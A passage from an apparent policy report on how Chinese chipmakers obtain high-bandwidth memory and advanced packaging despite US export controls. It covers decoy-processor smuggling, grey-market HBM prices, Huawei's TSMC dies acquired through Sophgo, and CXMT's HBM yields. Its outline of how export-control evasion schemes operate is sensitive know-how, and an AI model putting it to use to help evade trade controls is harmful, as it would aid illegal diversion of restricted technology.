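One accelerator in three would have at least one bad stack, and its good parts would normally be wasted too. If 99% of the stacks worked, 92% of accelerators would have no bad stacks. Buyers of salvaged memory therefore need to know how well the seller tests it, as well as its price.

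### The price of a smuggled stack

A chip broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. He didn't give the unit's capacity, but HBM3E stacks usually hold 24 or 36 gigabytes, which would cost $360 or $540 at Epoch AI's assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. DIGITIMES reports that Samsung and SK Hynix raised their HBM3E prices by nearly 20% for 2026, which would bring those figures to about $430 and $650.

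The broker's price is six to nine times the contract price, though the real multiple may be smaller because memory has been scarce all year and contract prices may have risen further. In September 2026, three people familiar with the Chinese market told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers had relied increasingly on grey-market HBM since the December 2024 controls, and that it typically cost several times what buyers elsewhere paid.

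The earlier price is the more surprising of the two. Several hundred dollars is roughly what a lawful buyer would have paid, so in late 2025 there was apparently little or no premium for smuggled HBM3E. A smuggler has to buy every stack but can sell only those that survive:

*income per stack bought = share of stacks that survive × resale price*

The survival rates below are only illustrations, and $500 stands in for "several hundred dollars".

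| Share of stacks that survive | Income per stack at $500 | Income per stack at $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $400 | $3,200 |
| 50% | $250 | $2,000 |
| 20% | $100 | $800 |

At the old price of $500, even a skilled workshop would barely cover the cost of a 24-gigabyte stack, with nothing left for the processor, the packaging or the couriers. A workshop selling at $4,000 could ruin four stacks out of five and still take in an average of $800 for each one it bought, more than the $650 that a 36-gigabyte stack might cost. If the broker's figures are right, the decoy trade in HBM3E became worthwhile only during the past year. That would explain why The Information says the technique "has begun to catch on", and why Grunewald and Akula saw little sign of it in February. But the broker may have misremembered the old price, or it may have applied to memory that had reached China more cheaply by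 another route.

### Do accelerator prices fit?

Prices of finished accelerators offer a partial check on the broker's account. Reuters' sources said that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a card with the Ascend 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. That is an increase of roughly $6,200 to $12,400 per card. The 950DT has four stacks, so if memory accounted for the whole increase, each stack had become about $1,600 to $3,100 more expensive, which is consistent with the rise the broker described. At his price, four stacks would cost $16,000, or 43% of the card's price.

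Cambricon, another Chinese designer, also raised the indicated price of its next chip, tentatively called the 690, by 20% to 30% over the same two months. The smaller firms MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases.

The older 910C board sells for a little over 110,000 yuan, about $16,400, but its eight memory stacks would cost $32,000 at the broker's price of $4,000 each. Huawei could not sell the board for so little if it were paying that much for memory. The most likely explanation is that 910Cs still use the cheaper HBM2E that Chinese firms stockpiled in 2024.

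The price of the 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. Strong demand for Chinese accelerators and a shortage of every kind of memory must therefore explain some of these increases. Prices show that HBM is scarce in China and that chipmakers are paying a lot for it, but they can't show how much of it arrived on decoy processors.

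### Why is Huawei asking customers for memory?

Stan, citing The Information, writes that Huawei told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory. The Korean accounts make a slightly weaker claim, that Korean HBM would make up a substantial part of the chip's memory. Huawei also asked some customers to obtain the memory themselves, because it can't buy from the Korean makers and Chinese makers can't produce enough. These customers are reportedly the main buyers of the smuggled stacks.

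This is hard to reconcile with Huawei's public statements. The company presents HiZQ, the 960DT's reported memory, as its own technology, though it hasn't said who makes it or where. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. HiZQ could be a brand name for memory that is partly or wholly Korean, or the 960DT could accept both Huawei's memory and standard stacks. Either way, the request makes sense only if the chip works with memory that customers can find on the grey market, which in practice means HBM that follows the published standard. A teardown of the 960DT, due in early 2027, should show whether the chip works with standard HBM.

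An AI chip typically needs six to eight stacks, so the memory alone costs $24,000 to $32,000 per chip at the broker's price, according to 한 (2026), in *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*. If the 960DT has eight stacks, as its published specifications suggest, a customer ordering 1,000 chips would have to find 8,000 stacks for about $32 million, plus spares to cover failures.

The arrangement shifts the expense and much of the risk from Huawei to someone else, and leaves fewer purchases in Huawei's own records. The US restrictions on Huawei still apply no matter who buys the memory.

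### How far can the account be trusted?

Almost everything published about the decoy trade in November 2026 comes from a single investigation by The Information. The British, Korean and American articles that followed mostly retell it. Stan says her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified it. TechRadar points out that the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. The Information said the full extent of the smuggling was unclear.

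The account is still worth taking seriously. The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people who know Huawei's supply chain, so it doesn't depend on one person. The smuggler described his own offence, which people seldom invent. Reuters had also reported a grey market in HBM at inflated prices two months earlier, although some of the same people may have talked to both outlets.

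The beginning of the route is its weakest part. SK Hynix and Samsung have more orders for advanced HBM than they can fill, from customers as large as Nvidia and Google, so it isn't clear how an obscure design firm with no successful product could get HBM3E "in volume". It might buy through distributors or pay well above the contract price, or the volumes might be modest. At $4,000 a stack, even 5,000 surviving stacks a year would bring in $20 million, which is good revenue for a small firm, but they would supply only 625 accelerators with eight stacks each.

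Samsung told The Information that it complies with export rules. SK Hynix said it follows both American and South Korean controls and has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Neither reply conflicts with the smuggler's story, because his firm would have been the customer. After TSMC's dies turned up in Huawei products in 2024, the US government investigated TSMC and ordered it to stop exporting AI chips to China. Korean press reports warn that Samsung and SK Hynix could face similar scrutiny.

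No government appears to have announced a seizure or a prosecution involving HBM on decoy processors. Authorities have caught people moving other chips in similar ways:

- In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced charges over graphics processors bound for China and Hong Kong. The shipping papers allegedly described them as generic computer parts.
- South Korean customs broke up an operation involving 53,000 American-made chips worth $11.6 million. Tom's Hardware reports that the company behind it sent some of them to China by air, undeclared, in 144 separate trips.
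- Malaysian customs found $12 million worth of AI chips inside 30 servers in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

The company in the Korean case carried chips through airports from August 2020 to August 2023 before customs caught it, so the absence of an HBM case so far is only weak evidence that no such trade exists.

### Is it smuggling if the package passes?

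Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* raises the question of whether bringing memory into China attached to other processors counts as smuggling if it is technically legal. The legality varies by step, but the practice is mostly illegal, at least for people who know the plan.

| Step | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| The memory maker or a distributor sells stacks to the design firm | Legal without a licence if the firm is outside China and has no Chinese parent, and the seller has no reason to suspect diversion |
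| A packaging house attaches the stacks to the processor | Legal if the packaging house doesn't know the purpose and meets its duties under the foundry rule |
| The design firm ships the packages to Hong Kong | Illegal if the firm intends to have the memory removed |
| Couriers carry the packages to the mainland | Illegal for anyone who knows of the earlier violation |
| A workshop removes the stacks and sells them | Illegal without a licence, because the stacks are bare HBM again |
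| A customer hands the stacks over for use in an Ascend | Illegal without a licence under the restrictions on Huawei |

TechRadar argues that processing can hardly be the dominant function of a package when nearly all of its value is in its memory. A defendant could reply that the processor works. But evasion is itself an offence, so prosecutors would only need to prove that the exporter planned to have the memory removed.

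That proof is harder to get than in an ordinary smuggling case, where a customs officer can open a box labelled "generic computer parts", find advanced graphics processors, and see that the label is false. A box of decoy packages contains processors, as declared, so opening it doesn't reveal a false label. Investigators would need to follow the goods to the workshop, or obtain messages and payment records that show what the buyers were paying for.

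Carrying the packages over the border in commuters' bags suggests that the exporter doubts they are lawful. US export law treats Hong Kong and the mainland as the same destination, so an exporter who believed the packages were lawful would gain nothing under US rules by using couriers instead of an ordinary freight company to take them to Shenzhen. Couriers avoid a customs record that names the mainland recipient. If they don't declare the goods, they also break Chinese customs law, which makes that part of the route smuggling in the ordinary sense, whether or not US law allows the export.

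The memory makers and packaging houses, by contrast, may have seen only a customer with a poor product. But sellers must investigate red flags such as a large order of the most expensive memory for a processor that nobody wants. Packaging houses have also faced stricter rules since 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of a new US regulation, explains that they now have fewer ways to clear chips for designers that the US has neither approved nor authorised. The smuggler's firm is probably one of these designers. These rules cover only chips made with fairly modern processes, though, and nobody has published which process is used to make the decoy processors.

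### Memory inside working accelerators

HBM also enters China in processors that people buy for their computing power. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a total processing performance of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the controls could begin to apply to a chip of its size. It needed no export licence until April 2025, when the US Commerce Department imposed one, according to Epoch AI. AMD's MI308, its model for China, carries HBM as well. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the US would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. The Wire China (2026) describes this as a reversal of years of policy.

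Like decoys, these packages contain memory that the buyer could not import separately, but here the buyer wants the processor. Nvidia and AMD sell them openly, and the memory normally stays in the package. The memory adds to the computing power available in China but does not help Huawei's production.

Someone could still strip the memory from these accelerators, but the press accounts of The Information's investigation describe no such case. Stripping a working H200 is financially unattractive. Its six stacks would fetch $24,000 at the broker's price if all survived, or $12,000 if half did, and the owner would destroy one of the best accelerators that a Chinese company can lawfully buy. Broken accelerators are a more likely source, because a card with a failed processor and working memory has little other use, but they are in limited supply.

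H200 memory would not suit every Ascend chip either. Each H200 stack holds 24 gigabytes, but a 960DT with eight stacks needs 36 gigabytes per stack. The smaller 950DT would be a better match in both capacity and speed if its interface accepts standard HBM3E.

HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026) reports that Chinese firms are dismantling Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 gaming cards and building the graphics processors and memory into AI accelerators. The cards use GDDR7 memory, which comes as separate chips soldered to an ordinary circuit board. These chips are much easier to remove than an HBM stack on an interposer, so the practice is poor evidence that anyone is salvaging HBM from Nvidia's data-centre chips.

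## Which Chinese designers get advanced packaging outside mainland China?

Chinese companies can still lawfully buy CoWoS-class packaging abroad for less powerful chips, but hardly any can buy it for a powerful AI accelerator. TSMC and Samsung sold it to them openly until October 2022. Huawei probably has its Ascend chips packaged on the mainland and doesn't need foreign plants. Packaging abroad matters more to smaller designers and to memory smugglers, who need a place outside China where a supplier can deliver HBM without a licence.

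### When TSMC and Samsung did the whole job

In December 2019, Samsung announced that it was ready to produce Baidu's first Kunlun AI chip. Samsung would make the logic die on its 14-nanometre process and join it to HBM2 with I-Cube, its equivalent of CoWoS. The company also makes HBM, so a Chinese designer could get all the main parts of an accelerator from one Korean supplier.

Biren, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2019, bought a similar service in Taiwan. The graphics analyst Jon Peddie writes in *China’s Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions* that TSMC made Biren's BR100, announced in August 2022, on a 7-nanometre process and packaged it with CoWoS. The chip had 77 billion transistors and up to 64 gigabytes of HBM2E. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Tom's Hardware, also names TSMC and CoWoS.

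Biren also sold half of this chip as the BR104, with one logic die instead of two. SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, published in 2022, lists the BR104's memory bandwidth as 819 gigabytes per second, which two of the slower HBM2E stacks would provide. The BR100 therefore probably carried four 16-gigabyte stacks, the same number and type as an Ascend 910B.

Chips described as "packaged by TSMC" were sometimes only partly packaged there. For Biren's chips and Nvidia's A100 and H100, TSMC cut up the wafers and did part of the packaging, and other companies could do the rest. At the time, Nvidia had most of that remaining work done in China. For AMD's MI250X accelerator, TSMC did none of the packaging and shipped the wafers to Taiwan's ASE, which cut them up and packaged the chips. SemiAnalysis added that several mainland companies could already join dies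 on an interposer themselves.

### Slower chips to keep access to TSMC

The US controls of October 2022 restricted chips that exceeded two limits at once. One was a total processing performance of 4,800, and the other was a data rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. The BR100's processing performance was about 16,400, far above the limit, so Biren tried to get under the data-rate limit instead. The chip had eight links of 64 gigabytes per second each, plus another connection of 128:

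*8 × 64 + 128 = 640 GB/s*

*7 × 64 + 128 = 576 GB/s*

Biren changed the published specifications from eight links to seven. SemiAnalysis objected that US officials could not verify that the eighth link was disabled. Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022) reported that TSMC had suspended production for Biren before deciding whether the chips exceeded the limits. The US put Biren on the Entity List in 2023, which cut it off from TSMC, according to The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*.

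SemiAnalysis wanted the weaker BR104 banned too, arguing that Chinese packaging houses could take apart the chip's CoWoS assembly and build BR100s from the recovered logic dies with pre-2010 equipment. It gave no example of anyone doing this. Two and a half years later, it accused Faraday of supplying memory through permitted packages bought for the parts inside.

In October 2023, the US dropped the data-rate limit from its export controls, so designers had to reduce computing power itself to comply. Two Shanghai companies, MetaX and Enflame, sent TSMC downgraded designs late that year, according to two of the four unnamed sources in a June 2024 Reuters report. MetaX, founded by former AMD executives, called its weaker chip the C280. It ran out of its best chip, the C500, in China in the first half of 2024.

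Bloomberg Law's *China AI Chipmakers Downgrade Designs to Keep TSMC Access* (2024) only summarises the Reuters report. Neither designer responded to Reuters, and TSMC would not discuss individual customers. It isn't clear whether TSMC made either of the downgraded chips in volume, or who would have packaged them.

These customers were small compared with Huawei. MetaX's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), its prospectus for a share sale in Shanghai, gives total sales of just over 25,000 processors by the end of March 2025. Even with eight stacks each, these would hold only about 200,000 stacks, less than 2% of the reported stockpile. The memory Huawei would use in a few weeks can therefore supply a designer of this size for years.

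### Orders to Malaysian packaging firms

By December 2023, a growing number of Chinese designers were asking Malaysian companies to assemble graphics processors. The main account, Reuters' *Chinese firms look to Malaysia for assembly of high-end chips* (2023), relies on three people who knew of the discussions. Two of them said the companies had already agreed on some contracts. The Malaysian firms would only assemble the chips, not make the wafers, and this broke no US rule at the time.

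The designers went abroad partly because they feared that Washington would extend its sanctions, and because chips assembled outside China might be easier to sell in other countries. Analysts also told Reuters that smaller Chinese designers were struggling to get enough advanced packaging at home.

Unisem, which is majority-owned by the Chinese packaging group Huatian, received more business and enquiries. Its chairman, John Chia, wouldn't discuss clients, but he said many Chinese design houses had come to Malaysia to set up additional sources of supply. He called Unisem's business "fully legitimate and compliant" and said most of its customers in Malaysia were American.

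The report is good evidence that companies were looking for packaging capacity, but weak evidence that anyone in Malaysia was attaching HBM for Chinese designers. Only some of the companies wanted advanced packaging, a term that covers many ways of combining dies, with or without HBM. A graphics processor can also use ordinary memory chips on a circuit board instead of HBM, as gaming cards do. The sources named no designer or chip, and no later report appears to identify a Chinese accelerator that received its HBM in Malaysia.

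Other Chinese packaging groups have plants in the region. Tongfu runs one in Malaysia with AMD and announced an expansion in 2022. JCET completed its purchase of a testing facility in Singapore in 2021. These plants don't necessarily have CoWoS-class lines, and testing a chip doesn't involve attaching memory to it.

These plants are also less useful for getting round the memory ban than their locations suggest, because the ban covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese group's plant in Singapore or Malaysia is in much the same legal position for HBM deliveries as one in China. A plant owned by a Taiwanese, Korean or Malaysian company is more useful to someone trying to obtain HBM.

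### How Sophgo obtained dies for Huawei

Huawei obtained its TSMC dies through Sophgo, a Chinese designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain. Sophgo allegedly ordered the dies as its own and passed them on to Huawei, according to reports cited in heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*.

The arrangement came to light around the time of TechInsights' 910B teardown in October 2024. TSMC says it alerted the Taiwanese and US authorities that month, Taiwan News reports. TSMC also stopped supplying Sophgo, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Sophgo quickly issued a statement denying any connection with Huawei, as TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) notes. The US Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

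Early estimates of how many chips Huawei obtained through intermediaries were much too low. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote that Huawei had secured "thousands" of advanced wafers through Sophgo and other Chinese designers, which they considered few compared with what SMIC was making for Huawei. Later estimates are in millions of dies.

| Source | Date | Estimate of Ascend dies from TSMC |
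|---|---|---|
| Government officials cited by CSIS | March 2025 | More than 2 million |
| Analysts cited by Reuters | April 2025 | Nearly 3 million |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | More than 2.9 million |

CSIS calculates that a wafer holds about 80 of these 666-square-millimetre dies. Even if every die worked, making 2.9 million of them would take about 36,000 wafers.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis valued the wafers at about $500 million, according to a post on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki. That comes to about $170 per die. At an illustrative price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers with room for 4 million dies. If 2.9 million were usable, the yield would be 73%, which is plausible for a process TSMC had been running since 2018. The value and the quantity are therefore consistent, but both come from SemiAnalysis.

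The dies were particularly valuable because SMIC struggled to make them. CSIS's sources said that only about 16 of the 80 dies on an SMIC wafer, or 20%, were fully functional. At that rate, SMIC would have needed about 181,000 wafers, or nine months of its entire 7-nanometre output at the time, to match 2.9 million good dies from TSMC. The Financial Times reported a yield of 40%, which would halve the time to four and a half months. CSIS's sources said the newspaper's figure was wrong.

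### Was the order lawful even for Sophgo?

TSMC would probably have needed a licence to supply these dies even if Sophgo had wanted them for its own use. Each die has a total processing performance of 6,400, half that of a 910C, and the limit for data-centre processors has been 4,800 since October 2023. But a foundry relies on its customer to report a die's performance, and Sophgo had a strong incentive to understate it.

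In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025) explains that US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the unauthorised sales. On Patel's figure of $500 million, the maximum fine would be $1 billion, which is about the reported penalty. TSMC said it was cooperating with the Commerce Department.

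TSMC warned in its annual report that it could not guarantee full compliance with export controls despite its efforts. Twenty months after the Reuters report, the US government does not appear to have announced a penalty or a settlement. The investigation may still be open, or officials may have dropped it without saying so.

### How long would the dies last?

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use up the TSMC dies within nine months, or by about June 2026. SemiAnalysis's shipment figures make this plausible. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the Ascend chips it counted for 2024 and 2025 would contain about 2 million dies if all those not listed as 910Cs were 910Bs. If a quarter of packages failed and their dies were lost, Huawei would have used about 2.6 million.

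A stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies could have covered all of that and left some for 2026. With only 2 million, Huawei would have needed at least 600,000 from SMIC. SMIC was supplying some dies throughout, so the TSMC stock could have lasted longer in either case.

The number of dies also matches the amount of memory surprisingly well. Each die works with four HBM stacks, in the 910B and the 910C alike:

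*2.9 million dies × 4 = 11.6 million stacks*

Samsung reportedly sold 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China before the ban. The match between this supply and what the dies needed could be a coincidence, especially since Baidu, Tencent and others bought some of that memory. But one would also expect a match if Huawei had known how many dies were coming and arranged to buy enough memory for them.

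SemiAnalysis suspects that Huawei still gets other kinds of chips from TSMC through shell companies. It believes these include the network switches in Huawei's CloudMatrix servers and a 5-nanometre version of its Kunpeng data-centre processor. No published teardown or order supports these suspicions.

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that US controls force all production of Chinese AI chips into mainland factories. That is what the controls are meant to do. Even if SemiAnalysis is right about switches and general-purpose processors, CFR's claim can still hold for AI accelerators, which are different products. Getting those switches and processors from TSMC would still help Huawei make more Ascends, since SMIC could use the freed capacity for Ascend dies.

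### The halt of November 2024

Other Chinese designers lost access to TSMC because its dies were discovered in Huawei's processors. In November 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI accelerators and graphics processors made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers, according to The Hindu (2024). The order took effect on 11 November. Fortune's *US to TSMC halt AI chip shipments to China* (2024) notes that the order came only weeks after TSMC told the US about the chips in Huawei's processors.

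The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that certain exports now need a licence. TrendForce says such letters let officials avoid the long process of writing a rule. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that TSMC told its Chinese customers any future supply would go through an approval process, probably involving Washington (*TSMC to suspend production of advanced AI chips for China from Monday*, 2024).

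The order affected large technology companies as well as start-ups. According to *Further Chip Restrictions on China*, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had depended on TSMC to make chips they designed, and ByteDance was developing AI chips with it. DIGITIMES reported that Samsung was not an easy replacement because it also uses American technology and faces the same restrictions.

The order covered chips, but it also cut off the simplest way to get foreign CoWoS-class packaging, because designers such as Biren had bought the logic die and the packaging together from TSMC. After the halt, such a designer would have needed to find another foundry, such as SMIC, and then persuade a foreign packaging house to work on that foundry's dies.

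### What Chinese designers can still buy abroad

Under the foundry rule of January 2025, a Chinese designer can still use an approved packaging house for a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit excludes powerful accelerators such as the BR100, which has 77 billion transistors, and would exclude even the BR104, which has half as many.

For modest chips, though, the rule gives Chinese designers a reason to move packaging out of China. A foreign foundry can more easily ship a 16-nanometre chip to a Chinese customer if an approved company packages it, and none of the big Chinese packaging groups is on the approved list. A designer that used to send its TSMC wafers to JCET might now have to use ASE or Amkor instead. The rule therefore leads to more lawful packages of the general kind that smugglers imitate. Faraday's project with Kiwimoore was ordinary business of this sort,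 although it began before the rule.

CSIS also worries that a trusted designer could order powerful chips from TSMC and secretly pass them to Huawei. The designer could be paid a lot for this, and Huawei might try the same with Samsung or Intel. No designer approved under the rule is publicly known to have done this. An approved designer would also have more to lose than Sophgo did, because the approval is very valuable to its normal business.

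The table sets out what is known about each designer. "Not reported" means that no published account identifies the item.

| Designer and chip | Logic die | Packaging | Memory | Date | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, first Kunlun | Samsung, 14 nm | Samsung, I-Cube | HBM2 | 2019–2020 | Strong; Samsung announced it |
| Biren BR100 | TSMC, 7 nm | TSMC, CoWoS | HBM2E, up to 64 GB | 2022 | Strong; several accounts agree |
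| MetaX C280 | Design sent to TSMC | Not reported | Not reported | Late 2023 | Moderate; two unnamed sources |
| Enflame, reduced design | Design sent to TSMC | Not reported | Not reported | Late 2023 | Moderate; same two sources |
| Unnamed designers' graphics processors | Not reported | Malaysia | Not reported | 2023 | Moderate for the orders, weak for any use of HBM |
| Kiwimoore networking product | Not reported | Arranged by Faraday; site not reported | Not reported | 2024 | Strong for the project; Faraday announced it |
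| Huawei Ascend 910C | TSMC through Sophgo, and SMIC | Probably mainland China | Mostly HBM2E | From 2024 | Strong for the TSMC die and the memory; the packaging site is an inference |
| MetaX C600 | Mainland supply chain | Mainland supply chain | HBM3E, 144 GB | 2025 | Moderate; trade reports |

### Where does Huawei package the Ascend?

No published source names the plant that packages Huawei's Ascend chips, but the evidence suggests it is in mainland China. CSIS says TSMC shipped the dies there, and SemiAnalysis says Samsung sold most of the memory directly to Chinese customers. With both parts already in China, Huawei would gain little by sending them out again for packaging. A foreign packaging company would also need a US licence to work on an Ascend, and it could lose its American equipment and customers if it were caught without one.

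CSIS wrote that about 75% of Huawei's 910Cs "survive" advanced packaging. The figure is a yield, so it doesn't show how many chips Huawei had packaged at the time. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025), which relies on a news agency's summary of the CSIS analysis, misreports it as the share of 910Cs that "have completed the advanced packaging process".

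CSIS estimated that the TSMC dies were enough for a million 910Cs, so the mistaken reading implies that Huawei had packaged 750,000 of them by March 2025. But SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship only 653,000 in all of 2025, and most of the Ascends it shipped in 2024 were 910Bs.

Industry observers often link Ascend packaging to SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC and JCET founded as a joint venture in 2014. SJ Semiconductor has been on the Entity List since December 2020, so it has less to lose from working for Huawei than a company that still depends on American customers. Huawei has not confirmed its packaging partners. JCET and Tongfu have the size and experience to do the work, but Patel and colleagues mention them for a different job, stacking Chinese-made DRAM into HBM.

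Huawei also wants to do more of the packaging itself. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes a state-backed network of factories around the company that is meant to cover every step of making an AI chip, including advanced packaging. That was a plan in 2024, and it doesn't show how much packaging those factories do now.

### Is there enough packaging capacity on the mainland?

No reliable total for mainland CoWoS-class capacity appears to be public, but one can estimate how much Huawei needs. The limiting step is measured in interposer wafers. For an interposer with an area of *A* square millimetres, the number that fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer is roughly:

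*π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)*

For the 666-square-millimetre Ascend die, this formula gives 80 dies per wafer, the same as CSIS's count. The 910C has two interposers. If each carries one logic die and four HBM2E stacks, the parts on each cover about 1,100 square millimetres, so an interposer with some space around them might measure 1,250 square millimetres. About 38 interposers of that size would fit on a wafer, enough for 19 packages.

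The 950DT has four memory stacks and two smaller logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Including room for its input/output dies, it might need a single interposer of 1,500 square millimetres, and about 30 of these would fit on a wafer. The table uses these sizes, a packaging yield of 80%, SemiAnalysis's shipment figures for 2025 and Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026.

| Year | Chip | Working chips | Interposer wafers per month |
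|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 910C | 653,000 | 3,600 |
| 2025 | 910B | 152,000 | 400 |
| 2026 | 910C | 430,000 | 2,400 |
| 2026 | 950DT | 320,000 | 1,100 |

Huawei would therefore have needed about 4,000 interposer wafers a month in 2025 and about 3,500 in 2026. If its partners made enough on the mainland in 2025, they can do so again in 2026. For comparison, SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month of its most advanced logic by the end of 2025. Interposers are much easier to make than logic chips because they have no transistors.

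The 950PR could add to the total because, although it probably has no HBM, Huawei still has to join its logic and input/output dies, perhaps on an interposer. Epoch AI expects 750,000 of these chips in 2026. If each used a 1,000-square-millimetre interposer, they would need another 1,600 wafers a month, bringing that year's total to about 5,000 a month. Huawei's partners would have to expand capacity by a quarter, which is not much for an industry that is investing heavily.

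Reports by SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI also suggest that packaging is not Huawei's main supply problem, since both identify HBM as the constraint. If packaging were scarcer than memory, Huawei would have HBM stacks waiting to be packaged and no reason to ask customers to find more.

### Would foreign packaging still help Huawei?

Foreign packaging houses could probably waste less of Huawei's memory than Chinese ones. SemiAnalysis assumes that Chinese yields are below those of TSMC, ASE and Amkor. If the yield rose from 75% to 95%, Huawei could make 1.54 million working 910Cs from a stockpile of 13 million stacks instead of 1.22 million, a gain of more than 300,000. The 95% figure is only an illustration of what a very good packaging line might achieve.

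Huawei has a strong incentive to package its chips outside mainland China, but it would be hard to do. It would have to send hundreds of thousands of recognisable dies abroad and get them back. A packaging house that tests a complete accelerator learns a lot about it, so Huawei couldn't hide the product as easily as Sophgo hid a bare die. There is no public evidence that Huawei has tried.

Packaging will matter more to Huawei over the next few years. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028, but Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's next process will fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from larger dies and more dies per package. Each added part makes a package more likely to fail, and each failure wastes more memory.

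### Who still needs a plant abroad?

Smaller Chinese designers have the best commercial reasons to look abroad, but they too are moving production to mainland China. MetaX, for example, developed its C600 around a mainland supply chain. TrendForce reports that MetaX started the C600 project in February 2024 with a budget of 1.37 billion yuan and aimed for small-scale production by the fourth quarter of 2025. MetaX planned to begin pilot tests of its next series, the C700, in the second quarter of 2026.

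MetaX's C600 shows that a designer can package its chips in mainland China and still depend on foreign memory. The chip's 144 gigabytes of HBM3E would take six 24-gigabyte stacks or four 36-gigabyte ones, and Chinese makers were not producing HBM3E in volume. MetaX could lawfully have bought foreign stacks until the end of 2024, ten months after it began the project. If it didn't buy enough then, it now has to find HBM3E on the grey market or wait for a Chinese supplier. Published accounts don't identify the source of the C600's memory.

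Small designers may also have trouble getting a place on mainland packaging lines. CSIS's sources said that Huawei can limit its competitors' access to SMIC's capacity because it is a very large customer and has influence with the government. Huawei may have similar power over packaging houses. Reuters' 2023 report of shortages among smaller designers is consistent with this, although those shortages may have eased since.

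Smugglers need a foreign packaging house mainly for its location, and they need little work from it. Suppose a smuggler ordered 10,000 decoy packages, each with four memory stacks and a 400-square-millimetre processor. About 50 interposers of 1,000 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so the order would take only 200 wafers. It would contain 40,000 stacks, enough for 5,000 Ascend 910C packages if every stack survived removal. A large packaging house could fill an order of that size without finding the volume unusual.

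## How much high-bandwidth memory can Chinese makers supply?

Chinese makers probably supplied fewer than two million HBM stacks for the accelerators built in 2026, compared with about 13 million in the stockpile. Nearly all of the Chinese-made stacks came from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, which began mass production of HBM3E only in November and still discards most of what it makes. Its HBM output could grow several times over in 2027 if it uses as many wafers for HBM as analysts expect.

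### From samples to mass production

CXMT reportedly sent Huawei samples of HBM3 in 2025. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-high HBM3 stacks steadily in June 2026, and that it might skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, which customers would want by 2027.

On 31 August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, a trial run before a product is fully qualified, and put mass production in 2027 at the earliest. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, were already testing the memory.

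The often-quoted yield of 20% to 30% comes from two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (28 October 2026). They put SK Hynix's yield at around 70%. One expected limited production within two months.

The December reports of mass production come from a 5 December note in which Morgan Stanley said that CXMT had started in November with a yield of about 40%. According to 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, the note reached the Korean press through Chinese media. Downing wrote on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Both claims can be right, because a company can ship very little for months after it begins mass production.

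CXMT's product may also be slower than its name suggests. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. Huawei's 950DT needs 1 terabyte per second from each of its four stacks, or 4 in total, but four standard HBM3 stacks would provide about 3.3.

### What the yield figures mean

The estimates of CXMT's yield may differ partly because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues separate two stages in their model of eight-high HBM3. About 35% of the DRAM dies pass the test on the wafer, and about 70% of the stacks built from good dies work:

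*0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25%*

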